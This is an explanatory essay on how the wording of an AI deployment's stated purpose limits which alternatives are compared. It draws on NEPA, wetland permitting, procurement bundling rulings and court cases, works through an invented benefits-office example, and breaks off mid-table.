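# How the stated purpose of an AI deployment determines which alternatives count

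## What is an alternatives requirement, and why does it start from a stated purpose?

An alternatives requirement is a rule that makes an organisation consider other ways of achieving the same purpose before it carries out a plan that could do harm. The written comparison is called an alternatives analysis. Environmental law has relied on such rules for more than fifty years, and some writers on AI now want similar rules for it. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, propose one for policing and other public services. Under their proposal, an agency should check whether a narrower tool could meet the operational need before it adopts a general-purpose AI system, and if none could, it should record that finding.

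Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "the same end". Before anyone can list alternatives, someone has to write down what the system is for. This is usually the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, rather than the developer that built it. The deployer's written account is called the stated purpose. An option that cannot serve the stated purpose is excluded before anyone asks how dangerous it is, so a firm that writes "we need a general agent" has already ruled out many alternatives.

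### NEPA and the impact statement

The best-known alternatives requirement is in the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US statute that became law on January 1, 1970. It binds federal agencies in what they do, fund or permit, so it can apply to a state highway or a private mine. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) puts the number of federal actions subject to NEPA at over 100,000 a year. When an action is likely to affect the environment significantly, the agency must write an environmental impact statement, a long document that describes the expected effects and compares the proposal with alternatives.

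By the same estimate, 1% or less of actions get a full impact statement, about 4% get a shorter environmental assessment, and 95% or more fall into categories that normally have no significant effect. An AI version of NEPA would need a similar way to decide which deployments require a full statement.

The original act required only "alternatives to the proposed action". Congress rewrote the clause in June 2023, and the statement must now cover a reasonable range of alternatives that are technically and economically feasible "and meet the purpose and need of the proposal" (U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*). Agencies already worked that way under regulations from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA. The Council withdrew those regulations in 2025, but the link between purpose and alternatives remains because Congress had put it in the statute.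 The text may change again. The *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, as introduced, has a title on NEPA. The Senate passed the bill on November 20, 2026 and sent it to the House, according to the bill tracker More Than Just Parks in *The Permitting Bill (BAAJA)*.

The responsible federal official answers for the impact statement. It goes to other agencies with relevant expertise, the Council, the President and the public, and it accompanies the proposal through the agency's own review. Near the start, the notice that announces the statement must invite public comments on alternatives. Since 2023 the U.S. Code has required agencies to let a project's sponsor draft the document under supervision. The agency must then evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for its contents. The sponsor may therefore write the whole document, including the statement of the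 project's purpose. An AI deployer that wrote its own alternatives analysis would be in much the same position, but it might have no agency checking the draft.

### Why the purpose comes first

Every NEPA document must include a short statement of purpose and need. *Defining the Purpose and Need and Determining the Range of Alternatives* (2016), a handbook for people who write these statements, ranks adopting the purpose and need among the most consequential decisions in the NEPA process. The handbook is published by the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO).

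The project team starts with a broad list of options. It then uses a standard set of criteria to remove those that do not meet the purpose and need or are unreasonable on other grounds, such as cost or engineering. If too many remain, the team may merge similar ones. Only the remaining options get a detailed study of their environmental effects. An option that does not meet the purpose is "by definition, unreasonable", in the handbook's words, and the agency can dismiss it with a brief explanation.

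Suppose a town's river bridge jams every morning, and people suggest building a second bridge, widening the old one, adding a bus lane, running a ferry, or moving the start of the school day. If the purpose is to cut the morning delay at the crossing, all five go on the list, and the team checks whether each would cut it. The team considers the ferry's effect on fish later, and only if the ferry is still on the list.

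It makes sense to start from the purpose, because without one the list of alternatives would be endless. The town could also spend the money on a solar farm, which might do the environment a lot of good but would not help anyone cross the river. An agency needs some test of relevance, and the project's purpose is the obvious one. But this test does not account for harm, even though it determines which options anyone will examine for harm. US courts have warned agencies against defining a purpose so narrowly that only one option can meet it.

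### A duty to consider and a duty to choose

NEPA requires agencies to consider alternatives but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not require them to select the most protective one. An agency that has properly studied a cleaner option may still pick a dirtier one. The Supreme Court has held that the act "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".

Section 404 of the Clean Water Act, under which the US Army Corps of Engineers issues permits for work that affects wetlands and other waters, goes further. It requires the selection of the practicable alternative that does the least harm to aquatic resources. Careful wording of a project's purpose can weaken this duty too. AASHTO notes that an alternative which does not meet the purpose is generally not "practicable" under section 404 either, so the Corps can drop it from the comparison. If anything, the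 applicant (the party asking for the permit) has more reason to care about the wording than under NEPA. A less harmful option that stays in the comparison can force the applicant to give up its preferred design, while under NEPA it only adds some pages of analysis.

A rule for AI could impose a duty to consider alternatives, such as "Document the alternatives you considered", or a duty to choose among them, such as "Use the least risky system that does the job". Under the second rule, the deployer still has to say what the job is. Relins and Birks propose something closer to a duty to choose, since they would have agencies prefer a narrow tool wherever one is viable.

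### What the options are in an AI deployment

Neither NEPA nor section 404 has anything to say about which software an organisation should pick, and the parallel goes no further than the order of the steps. The options themselves are also less familiar than bridges and ferries. Suppose a dental practice gets forty emails a day about appointments and wants help with them. It could consider at least these:

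| Option | What it is | What the dental practice would have |
|---|---|---|
| General agent | A system that plans and acts across many kinds of task, usually with access to several accounts or tools | An assistant with access to the inbox, the diary and the payment account, and an instruction to look after bookings and whatever else comes up |
| Narrow tool | A system that does one defined task, because its maker built or restricted it that way | A booking assistant that reads appointment emails and offers free slots, and can do nothing else |
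| Smaller model | A language model with fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and less general ability than the leading models, often with extra tuning for one task | A small model on the practice's own computer that sorts emails into bookings, cancellations and everything else |
| Fixed workflow | A sequence of steps that people set in advance; a model may carry out some of the steps but does not choose them | Software that extracts the name and date, checks the diary, gets a draft reply from a model, and waits for the receptionist to press send |
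| Combination | Several narrower tools, with or without staff, that together cover the work | The sorting model, an online booking page and a reminder service, with the receptionist handling the odd cases |
| No AI | People, with or without ordinary software | The receptionist answers the emails |

These categories overlap. A small model can write the drafts inside a fixed workflow, and a combination may include any of the others except a general agent. "No AI" roughly corresponds to the no-action alternative in an impact statement, where the agency describes what happens if it does nothing. NEPA now requires agencies to analyse any environmental harm that would come from doing nothing, and a fair AI comparison would likewise include the harm of not using AI, such as patients waiting three days for a reply.

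Whether a system counts as an agent or a fixed workflow depends on the definition used. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard meaning of "agent" in the field and compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls agents "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". If the dental practice let its workflow send replies without the receptionist, the result might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition, but it would not under Anthropic's, because people had fixed the steps. Anthropic's definition is more useful for an alternatives analysis because it separates agents from fixed workflows, and a deployer should compare the two.

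### A product without one defined task

OpenAI's Dots are a product at the general end of this range. OpenAI launched these personal agents on September 29, 2026, saying they "can do nearly anything", as Capelouto (2026) reported in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*. The examples in CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* include scheduling meetings, arranging travel, budgeting, debugging computer systems and writing software. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

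That description doesn't name a task. In the launch entry in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), OpenAI tells customers to give the dot a goal, connect the apps it needs and define what it may do on its own, so the customer sets its purpose, access and limits.

OpenAI also sells products with more specific purposes. On the same day, it released a Meetings plugin, which takes meeting notes and saves a summary with action items. Its workspace agents for businesses have names that read like job titles, such as Product Feedback Router and Weekly Metrics Reporter, as Neowin reported in *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT*. A business that wants the Meetings plugin can state its purpose in one line and easily find alternatives, such as another note-taking program or a colleague who takes notes. A business that wants Dots has to write the purpose itself. If it uses the product's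 own description, only a product like Dots can meet that purpose.

Forlini reported that in November OpenAI began routing some of the tasks people give their Dots to models that use less computing power than its top model. OpenAI did this to reduce costs. A general agent can therefore include lesser models, so a deployer should not always treat agents and lesser models as competing options. The change suggests that many everyday tasks do not need the strongest model, but it doesn't show whether they need an agent.

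### Why generality can matter for safety

Giving a system more abilities also gives it more ways to make mistakes. If the dental practice's booking assistant misreads an email, it offers a patient the wrong slot. A general agent with access to the payment account and the full inbox could misread the same email and refund the wrong person, or write to every patient on the list.

An assistant needs more access as its range of tasks grows. It cannot arrange travel, for example, without a calendar and some means of paying. Parvez (2026) noted in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* that Dots and Muse, the rival assistant from Meta, can reach a user's emails, logins and calendar events. Users decide how much access to grant, so a cautious user can limit what a general agent can reach. But each task that a deployer adds to the purpose is a reason to connect another account.

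Most of Relins and Birks's argument concerns testing. The maker of a narrow tool has to define the task in advance and collect examples of correct answers. The maker can then measure an error rate and break it down by ethnicity, age or sex to look for bias, and users of similar tools elsewhere can learn something from the findings. A general-purpose model writes open-ended text on any subject, and most of that text has no agreed standard of correctness. Findings from one setting carry over poorly to the next, so each organisation has to gather its own evidence.

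This argument is about how much anyone can know about a system's safety before using it, and it does not show that general systems cause more harm. Relins and Birks say that narrowness does not guarantee safety, and they cite narrow AI tools in criminal justice, where facial recognition and the prediction of reoffending have a history of bias and error. A deployer has to test whether a narrower option is safer for a particular job.

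They also insist that the distinction "must follow the model, not the wrapper". They would still count a dental booking assistant as general-purpose AI if it consisted of a leading general model behind tight permissions. Their definition of a narrow tool is therefore stricter than the everyday one. Tight permissions address much of the worry about actions and access, because the assistant cannot spend money from an account it cannot reach, but they help less with testing. A single task gives the tester something definite to check, but the replies are still free text from a model that nobody trained for dental appointments. A deployer who lists "narrow tool" among the alternatives should therefore say whether it means a narrow model or a general model with tight permissions.

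## How does the wording of a purpose remove options?

A stated purpose sets requirements, the conditions that an option must meet to stay in the comparison. Each requirement has a threshold, the level of performance that meets it. If the dental practice writes "answer patients' emails within one working day", the requirement is to answer the emails promptly and the threshold is one working day.

AASHTO advises project teams to decide early how to tell whether an option meets the purpose. If a project has two purposes, the team should write separate criteria for each. Screening options against these criteria is then mechanical enough to write as a formula.

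### The screening formula

Let A be the list of options and R the set of requirements. The surviving set, F(R), is:

F(R) = {a in A : performance of a on r ≥ threshold of r, for every r in R}

In words, an option survives if it reaches the threshold on every requirement. (For cost, waiting time and other measures where less is better, the sign flips.)

Adding a requirement can remove options or leave the surviving set unchanged, but it can never bring an option back. Suppose R′ contains every requirement in R plus one more. Any option that meets R′ also meets R, so F(R′) lies inside F(R). Raising a threshold has the same effect, since an option that scores at least 95 also scores at least 90. More options survive only if someone deletes a requirement, lowers a threshold or adds new options to the list.

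The formula also eliminates an option that does very well on nine requirements but falls one point short on the tenth, just as it eliminates options that do nothing useful.

A deployer can write a requirement meant to prevent harm into the purpose, such as "must have no access to the payment account", which would rule out the general agent. AASHTO generally advises against putting this kind of condition in the purpose of a transport project. It treats environmental protection as part of how the project is carried out, although a team may still reject an option separately for its environmental effects. If AI deployers followed the same practice, their stated purposes would exclude an option only if it could not do what was needed.

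A purpose statement that leaves only one option was not necessarily written to favor that option. Honolulu compared four options for a busy 25-mile travel corridor: building nothing, improving the buses, building an elevated lane for express buses and carpools, and building a railway. The project's purpose statement required faster and more reliable service than buses in congested traffic could offer, and the reason for that requirement is obvious. The city's analysis concluded that only the railway satisfied the purpose and need, according to *Honolulutraffic.com v. Federal Transit Administration* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2012). AASHTO lists the project among those whose purpose statements courts have upheld.

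### Two senses of "broad" and "narrow"

The Seventh Circuit wrote in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), "The broader the purpose, the wider the range of alternatives." A broad purpose in this sense, the usual one under NEPA, sets few requirements, so many options satisfy it. Software buyers are more likely to use "broad" to mean that a purpose covers many tasks.

A purpose can cover many tasks and still be narrow in NEPA's sense, meaning that few options can meet it. "One system able to handle any request" is very narrow in this sense because an option must handle every task in an office to qualify. "Get decisions to claimants sooner" names a single outcome but is broader, since more staff, a form reader or a general agent could all contribute to it.

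Much of the confusion comes from the word "any", which can mean "every" or "at least one". If a system must be able to handle any request, it must handle every kind, so each kind of request adds a requirement that can rule out options. If the purpose were to do any one of these tasks for the staff, an option that did only one would qualify. A regulator who wants to know whether a purpose is narrow should therefore count the options that satisfy it, not the tasks it mentions.

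A purpose can also be too broad. Kirsch and Rippy (1991), in *Defining the Scope of Alternatives in an EIS After Citizens Against Burlington*, quote the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which ruled on the expansion of Toledo's airport. The court said that an agency's goals are too broad if "an infinite number of alternatives" could achieve them, and it also warned against goals that only one option can meet. "Improve public services" would be too broad a purpose for an AI system.

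The same court later decided how broadly to read a purpose in *City of Alexandria v. Slater* (1999). The Federal Highway Administration wanted to replace the congested Woodrow Wilson Bridge near Washington, and it studied only twelve-lane designs in detail. A lower court read the purpose as meeting the region's future transport needs in general, so it found that a ten-lane bridge deserved full study. The appeals court found that the agency had stated a more specific purpose, which was to meet traffic needs twenty years after approval, and that ten lanes would not be enough.

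### A worked example

Suppose a benefits office has four routine tasks: sorting mail, extracting fields from forms, drafting replies and booking appointments. It also gets a few unusual requests, such as a claimant asking whether a dead parent's unpaid benefit can go to a sibling abroad. The office considers six options, the last of which combines the three narrow tools, the smaller model for drafting, and staff for the unusual requests.

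The numbers below are invented and describe no real product. Each score is the percentage of test cases that an option handles acceptably, and a dash means the option cannot do the task.

| | Sort mail | Extract form fields | Draft replies | Book appointments | Unusual requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share of workload (staff hours)** | 40% | 30% | 20% | 6% | 4% |
| **Threshold** | 95 | 97 | 90 | 95 | 80 |
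| General agent | 97 | 98 | 94 | 96 | 85 |
| Mail sorter (narrow tool) | 98 | – | – | – | – |
| Form reader (narrow tool) | – | 99 | – | – | – |
| Booking tool (narrow tool) | – | – | – | 99 | – |
| Smaller model in a fixed workflow | 96 | 95 | 91 | – | – |
| Combination | 98 | 99 | 91 | 99 | 95 (staff) |

The office could screen these options against the purpose "one system able to handle any request", or treat each task as a separate purpose.

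| Option | "One system able to handle any request" | Tasks it passes when screened separately | Share of workload covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| General agent | Survives | All five | 100% |
| Mail sorter | Out | Mail | 40% |
| Form reader | Out | Forms | 30% |
| Booking tool | Out | Appointments | 6% |
| Smaller model in a fixed workflow | Out | Mail, replies | 60% |
| Combination | Out | All five | 96% by software, 4% by staff |

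The first purpose leaves only the general agent, so there is nothing to compare it with. The smaller model could do 60% of the work but is excluded because of the other 40%. The combination reaches the threshold on every task and is excluded only because it is not one system, so it would qualify if the office deleted the words "one system".

Screening by task keeps all six options under consideration for at least part of the work. It doesn't show that any of them is safer than the general agent, which would still have to be investigated. The workload shares measure hours rather than how much is at stake. Unusual requests are only 4% of the workload, but they might include requests from claimants who are about to lose their homes.

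The result also depends on whether someone has thought of the combination. An office choosing among three narrow tools and a workflow has fifteen possible selections, even before it decides what to leave to staff, and no vendor sells most of them as a package. AASHTO advises teams to put "hybrid" options on the preliminary list because overlooking them can force the team to reopen the screening later.

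In *Davis v. Mineta* (2002), the Tenth Circuit dealt with the Federal Highway Administration's approval of a new road crossing over the Jordan River in Utah. The agency had rejected wider roads at the existing crossings, better traffic management and public transport because each of them "standing alone" would not meet the project's purpose. It had never studied them together. The court called the failure to consider traffic management and public transport in combination one of the most egregious shortfalls in the agency's analysis.

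An option that does only part of a job does not always deserve consideration, however. In *City of Alexandria v. Slater*, opponents of the twelve-lane bridge argued that ten lanes would at least ease the congestion. The court replied that if the agency built too small a bridge, no one else would handle the remaining traffic. It contrasted this with an earlier case about national energy supply, where other agencies might have provided the rest of the solution. The benefits office is more like the energy case, since its existing staff can do what a form reader cannot.

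### Naming the solution

A deployer can exclude alternatives most directly by naming the preferred product in the purpose, as in "we need a general agent". Describing the product instead, as in "an assistant that plans its own steps across email, calendar and payments", can have the same effect.

Public buyers have rules against this, meant to protect competition between suppliers, not to reduce harm. Procurement Journey's *Technical Specification and Standards*, a Scottish guide for public buyers, tells them not to write "Hoover" when they mean a vacuum cleaner. The UK government's *Guidance on technical specifications* (2024) explains that tender documents must normally describe what a product has to do and how well, not its design. A buyer of fire doors, for example, should ask for 30 minutes of fire resistance and leave the construction to the maker. A software buyer might set a response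 speed or require that the product work with existing systems, but should not prescribe one operating model when others would do.

The benefits office could likewise replace "a general agent" with "an acceptable draft reply to each letter within one working day, saved to the claimant's file". A caseworker, a fixed workflow or a general agent could each meet that purpose.

Sometimes a buyer needs a particular design. The UK government's examples are a specific part for a customised vehicle and an exact shade of paint to match an organisation's branding. Likewise, a university that studies how general agents fail has to use a general agent.

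An organisation may also name a type of system because an earlier comparison led to it. Courts have upheld transport purposes that specified a bridge location or a form of public transport, and in some of AASHTO's examples the planning process had already considered and dismissed other options. A deployer who names a general agent for this reason should be able to show that comparison, although courts disagree about how much of an applicant's design an agency must take as given.

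### Bundling

Bundling means joining separate tasks into one purpose so that only a single system able to do all of them qualifies. An option must therefore pass the screen for every task. In the benefits office, three or four options pass the screen for each routine task, but only two pass for all of them, and the requirement for a single system rules out one of those two.

A purpose can combine several benefits as well as several tasks. Kirsch and Rippy imagine a company that wants to build a nuclear reactor in a region short of electricity. If the stated need is more electricity, the agency has to consider other ways of supplying it. If the purpose is to supply electricity, encourage the nuclear industry and stimulate the local economy, a gas plant doesn't qualify because it wouldn't encourage the nuclear industry.

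In *Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, Steinhoff argues that agencies often list as needs things that they merely want, such as economic development for the city around an airport. Options that would meet the real need with little environmental damage then have no chance of being chosen. An AI deployer could do the same by adding "modernise the office" or "give staff experience of agents" to the purpose. AASHTO's advice to highway agencies suggests a test for such additions. An agency should generally list safety as a purpose only if it has evidence of a safety problem, such as an accident rate above the state average, even though most new roads improve safety somewhat.

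US law on government contracts has more developed rules for when bundling is acceptable. Putting several needs into one contract can cut costs or improve performance (Congressional Research Service, 2015), but it shuts out firms that can do only part of the work. Those firms can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which will reject a bundle unless the agency has a reasonable basis for saying it needs one.

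At Fort Riley in Kansas, the Army put food services into the same contract as aircraft maintenance, fuel, ammunition supply and other logistics. Food made up about 15% of the contract's value. The Army had reserved the contract for small businesses and required the winner's own employees to do at least half the work, measured by personnel cost. EDP, the small firm already providing the food services, therefore could not bid for the main contract.

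In GAO's *EDP Enterprises, Inc* (2003), the Army argued that its doctrine treats feeding troops as part of logistics. GAO accepted this but saw no reason why one supplier had to do all the work that one office manages. Administrative convenience could not justify a bundle that restricted competition. Sharing staff between jobs could have justified it, but the Army had no evidence that this would happen. When GAO asked at a hearing whether someone who maintained aircraft could also work in food services, the Army's representative suggested that perhaps a warehouse worker could, but had no support for the suggestion.

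The Army also cited savings in an earlier competition for the work. GAO replied that such competitions generally save money and that nothing linked these savings to the bundling. AI deployers could easily make the same mistake. If the benefits office buys a general agent and saves a thousand hours of mail sorting, the mail sorter alone might have saved nearly all of them. To justify the bundle, the office would have to show how much more one system saves than separate tools would.

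Other agencies have met GAO's test. In the Teximara case, GAO let the Air Force combine grounds maintenance with 13 other services because the Air Force had reasonably found that this would bring significant savings and was necessary to meet its needs. GAO reached a similar result on military freight in *2B Brokers et al* (2006), despite protests from 90 firms. It has also accepted bundling that was necessary for military readiness.

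Similarity between items is not enough to justify bundling them. In *Allfast Fastening Systems, Inc* (1993), a defence agency had grouped 97 types of rivet into four lots, which it described as families. GAO upheld a protest because the agency gave no evidence that it needed to group them this way.

GAO's *Richard M. Milburn High School* (1991) is closer to the benefits office. The Army wanted one contractor for five education programmes and required college credit for coursework that was a small part of the contract. GAO found the requirement unduly restrictive and told the Army to leave that coursework out of the package. The 4% of the office's requests that are unusual can restrict the options in the same way if every option must handle them. The office could leave those requests out of the purpose and assign them to staff, or a regulator could separate the tasks itself, as the Army Corps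 of Engineers did with the proposed Plantation Landing resort.

### Requiring a single system

A deployer can list its tasks separately and still insist that one system do them all. The Army Corps made a similar assumption in *Simmons*, where it looked only for a single source of water to supply two users.

It isn't always clear what counts as one system. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose that a small general-purpose model should divide each query and send the parts to small specialist models, such as one for law and one for biochemistry. The user would see one system, but many models would do the work. The paper doesn't establish that such a system would suit a benefits office, but the proposal does mean that a deployer who wants staff to have one inbox can ask for one inbox without ruling out a combination of models.

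A single system may be preferable because work can go wrong as it passes between tools. In the invented example, the mail sorter sends 98% of letters to the right place, and the smaller model drafts an acceptable reply to 91% of the letters it receives. If a misdirected letter never gets an acceptable reply, and the two kinds of error are independent, the combination succeeds with 0.98 × 0.91, or about 89% of letters. This is just below the 90% threshold, so screening each task separately made the combination look better than it is. By the same calculation, the general agent succeeds with 0.97 × 0.94, or about 91%.

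The office could put this concern into the purpose directly by requiring that at least 90% of incoming letters get an acceptable reply. The combination would currently fail, but it would just meet the requirement if the sorter were right 99% of the time. A demand for "one system" would exclude the combination however well it worked. The office can also state its other reasons for wanting a single system, such as a complete record of who changed a claimant's file, as requirements that a combination could meet.

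### Thresholds, forecasts and start dates

Suppose the office raises the threshold for drafting replies from 90 to 94, the general agent's score. This rules out the smaller model and the combination, although the list of tasks hasn't changed. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises its members on public purchasing, says minimum requirements should be "relevant and proportionate to the objective". So the office needs a reason for 94 that does not depend on the product. It might be a legal standard, the quality of the letters its caseworkers write now, or evidence that the additional bad letters allowed by the lower threshold would make people miss payments. With such a reason, the office can properly set a threshold that only one product meets.

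The choice of measure can matter as much as the level. One study of the Woodrow Wilson Bridge found that ten lanes could carry up to 295,000 vehicles a day, only slightly fewer than the forecast for 2020, but it assumed an even flow all day. In the rush hour, the design that opponents favoured would have had less than half the capacity of the agency's choice, and the court thought rush-hour capacity was the measure that mattered. In the benefits office, an option might meet a target for average reply times and still fail in the week when everyone's annual forms arrive.

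The bridge also had to serve traffic that did not yet exist. The agency could defend this because a federal statute required it to plan twenty years ahead. As safeguards, AASHTO says an agency should explain any forecast that departs significantly from recent growth and should not use one that already assumes the new road, since roads can attract development and traffic.

A general agent could create its own demand in a similar way. Staff who have one may find new jobs for it, and counting those jobs in a forecast assumes the purchase that the forecast is supposed to justify. The office should forecast its workload as if it were not buying the agent. The office also has less reason than a highway agency to look far ahead, because replacing software after a year or two is usually easier than widening a bridge. A forecast is more convincing when the growth has a known cause and date, such as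 a new benefit that opens for claims in April.

A start date can exclude options that could do the work but are not yet ready. The office can subscribe to an off-the-shelf agent today, but might need two months to build and test a fixed workflow. If the stated purpose includes "in use by Monday", the workflow no longer qualifies. The UK government warns public buyers that short bidding deadlines, particularly together with overly prescriptive specifications, may limit innovation and bids from smaller firms. A short delivery date could plausibly have a similar effect.

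Some deadlines are real, such as the date a new law takes effect or the date the supplier withdraws the current system. Even then, the office should ask whether temporary staff could cover the gap. It should also count the time needed to test the general agent on the office's own cases. Buying the agent may take an afternoon, but if the office counts only the purchase time, it is comparing an untested product with a tested one.

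## What have courts done when agencies drew a purpose too narrowly?

The Seventh Circuit has said that an agency writing an impact statement must answer three questions in order: what the project is for, which alternatives are reasonable given that purpose, and how closely to study each one. Opponents of the project can challenge the answers in court. If the agency got the purpose wrong, its comparison of alternatives usually fails too.

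Agencies have discretion in writing a purpose, but they must not "unreasonably narrow" the alternatives "so that the outcome is preordained". The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska applied that wording, which comes from earlier appeals cases, in *Miller v. U.S. Forest Service* (2025). Judges ask whether the agency's choice was reasonable and explained, and what Congress has told the agency to do, but they do not draft a better purpose themselves.

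Whose goals count is less clear when a company or a city proposes the project and the agency only has to approve it. Two appeals courts have answered this question differently.

### An air cargo hub for Toledo

Burlington Air Express used to fly its cargo planes out of a Second World War hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana. It looked at seventeen sites in four midwestern states and chose Toledo Express Airport in Ohio as its new base. Toledo's port authority, which expected the move to create a thousand jobs, asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to approve new taxiways, a warehouse and, later, a longer runway. A park half a mile away contained one of the world's twelve communities of oak savanna, and nearby residents formed a group to stop the expansion.

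The FAA studied only two options in depth, which were approving the plan and taking no action. The group argued that it should also have studied leaving Burlington in Fort Wayne. Thomas (1991), in *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey*, rejected this argument for the majority of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (Clarence Thomas joined the Supreme Court later that year.)

Kirsch and Rippy set out the reasoning. An alternative is reasonable only if it would achieve the goals of the federal action. The agency chooses those goals and should consider the applicant's wishes. Congress had told the FAA to encourage new cargo hubs but had not put it in charge of choosing their locations. The FAA could therefore adopt the goals of launching a hub in Toledo and helping the local economy. Keeping Burlington in Fort Wayne would achieve neither.

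The group had relied on *Van Abbema v. Fornell*, an earlier Seventh Circuit case in which the court wanted agencies to look for other ways of achieving a project's general goal, including ways the applicant could not use. Thomas objected that it was unclear how to tell a general goal from a specific one, or who should do it. The benefits office illustrates the difficulty. Its general goal could be to send acceptable replies or to get money to people who need it, and each would produce a different list of options.

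Kirsch and Rippy found a different problem. The FAA never stated in its impact statement that its goal was to help Toledo's economy, and mentioned economic growth only as a benefit of the project. Thomas supplied the goal himself, although he thought courts should not do this. They also warned that the decision, read literally, would let any applicant reduce the analysis to two options by telling the agency that it would accept no changes.

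They proposed that agencies define the need before the purpose. The need is an objective account of what is lacking, and the agency should study every reasonable way to meet it, including ways outside its powers. The purpose can then reflect the agency's mission and explain why the agency prefers one of those ways.

Judge James Buckley dissented on the alternatives. He accepted that Toledo might well be the only suitable site, but pointed out that the FAA had never checked. Burlington's consultants had written a confidential report on the possible sites. The FAA did not summarise the report in the impact statement or say whether it had seen it. The consultants had recommended Toledo as a business judgement, without claiming that the other sites were unworkable.

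Burlington even conceded that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne. The main obstacle was that Toledo had offered a better funding package. In April 1990 Fort Wayne's airport authority wrote that it could probably arrange a similar package. When the FAA asked about reports of new talks, Burlington's chief executive replied that the company had no viable alternative to Toledo, and the FAA did not inquire further.

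Buckley thought the agency should have shown "a degree of skepticism" towards a company that stood to gain so much. The FAA could not order Burlington to stay in Fort Wayne, but it could refuse to approve the Toledo plan, and it needed to know about Fort Wayne to make that decision well. He also noticed that the FAA had counted Toledo's new jobs as a benefit without subtracting the jobs Fort Wayne would lose, which made taking no action look worse than it was.

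An AI deployer might similarly report that it had looked at seventeen products and found only one suitable. A regulator would ask to see the comparison under Buckley's approach, but might not have to under the majority's.

### One reservoir for two water users

In *Simmons*, six years later, the Seventh Circuit refused to let an applicant's preference determine the purpose. Marion, a city in southern Illinois, was short of water. Its reservoir could supply 1.1 million gallons a day, and the city got another 600,000 gallons elsewhere. The neighbouring Lake of Egypt Water District, with 15,000 rural customers, also wanted a new source. In 1989 Marion asked the Army Corps of Engineers for a permit to dam Sugar Creek. The new lake would supply the city, which would sell some of the water to the district.

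The lake would have flooded about a square mile and a half of wetlands, woods, fields and farms. The Corps first concluded, in a short environmental assessment, that this would have no significant impact, even though it called Sugar Creek "one of the last free-flowing streams in southern Illinois". Landowners and the Sierra Club sued. The trial judge cancelled the permit, partly because the Corps had never explained why both users needed to share a water source. The Corps then wrote a full impact statement, again compared only single sources, and reissued the permit in 1996.

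The Corps had never written "a single source" into the purpose, so the trial court in the second lawsuit had to infer it. A regulator who checked only the wording of a stated purpose could miss a requirement like this, which is easier to find by asking what all the options have in common.

The Corps first argued that it had to accept a single reservoir as the purpose because Marion, the applicant, wanted one. The Seventh Circuit replied that Marion's general goal was to supply water to the city and the district, and that a single reservoir was only one way to do that. It acknowledged that Thomas's court had taken the opposite view.

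The Corps also argued that a single source was the obvious solution because the two users were neighbours with the same problem. The court said the Corps was "maybe, even probably" right, since separate supplies might be far too expensive. But neither the Corps nor the public could know this until someone had examined that option. The court said it "defies common sense" to conclude that a shared problem must have a shared solution.

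Marion claimed that the Corps had considered separate sources and found that two projects would cost more than one, but the court found no cost figures or concrete proposals to support this. The court also considered whether the Corps might have relied on a contract under which Marion would supply the district if the dam went ahead. The contract could not justify assuming a single source either, because it depended on environmental approval, which in turn required a proper study of the alternatives.

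The court objected that the Corps had ignored a whole category of alternatives, supplying water from two or more sources. The Corps could have ignored that category only if the idea were absurd, though it did not have to examine every conceivable arrangement. The landowners gave the example of connecting Marion's treatment plant to an existing pipeline from Rend Lake, seven miles away, while Sugar Creek was twelve miles away. At one stage the Corps had wrongly assumed that Rend Lake was unavailable.

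The Seventh Circuit ordered the trial court to cancel the permit. Eight years after its application, Marion still had no new water supply. The judges regretted this and blamed the officials who had refused to look at obvious alternatives. The case also shows how much delay a late challenge to a purpose can cause. Questioning the need for a single source in 1989 would have taken much less time.

*Simmons* did not involve software, so applying it to AI is an inference. A deployer who wants one agent for many tasks can easily assume, as the Corps did, that a common problem, such as too much paperwork, needs a common solution. By the Seventh Circuit's reasoning, the benefits office could still choose one general agent, but it would first have to compare the agent with at least one arrangement of separate tools, even if it had already signed a contract for the agent.

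The benefits office has a better argument for a single system than the Corps had. Marion and the water district could draw from different lakes without interfering with each other, but errors can build up as a letter passes between tools.

### Private goals in the purpose

Thomas let the FAA build an applicant's goals into the purpose. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alaska, California and other western states, set a limit on this in *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Bureau of Land Management* (2010), a case about a landfill project and a mine developer's interests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Alaska summarised the decision in *Miller*. The Bureau's stated objectives included meeting the long-term demand for landfill, a valid public purpose. But the Bureau had also made three of the developer's private objectives defining characteristics of the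 project, so the Ninth Circuit rejected the purpose statement.

A landfill elsewhere could take all the waste and still not count as an alternative, because it would earn the developer nothing. An AI deployer would exclude alternatives in a similar way if it added "make use of the agent licences we have already bought" to its purpose.

### A growth forecast in the purpose

In *Miller*, a forecast narrowed the purpose of a US Forest Service project at the Mendenhall Glacier, near Juneau, Alaska. The visitor centre there dates from 1962, when planners expected about 23,000 visitors a year. The Forest Service now estimates around 700,000, and many arrive on cruise ships. In December 2023 it approved a new welcome centre, cabins, parking and trails, and a higher limit on visitor numbers.

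The stated purpose was to update the site to "accommodate projected future visitor use" while protecting the area's character and beauty. Just before stating this purpose, the Forest Service projected that visitor numbers would grow about 2% a year for thirty years, reaching a million by 2050. It then studied six ways to proceed, as well as taking no action.

| Alternative | Growth assumed | Period of growth | Visitor centre capacity (visits per year) |
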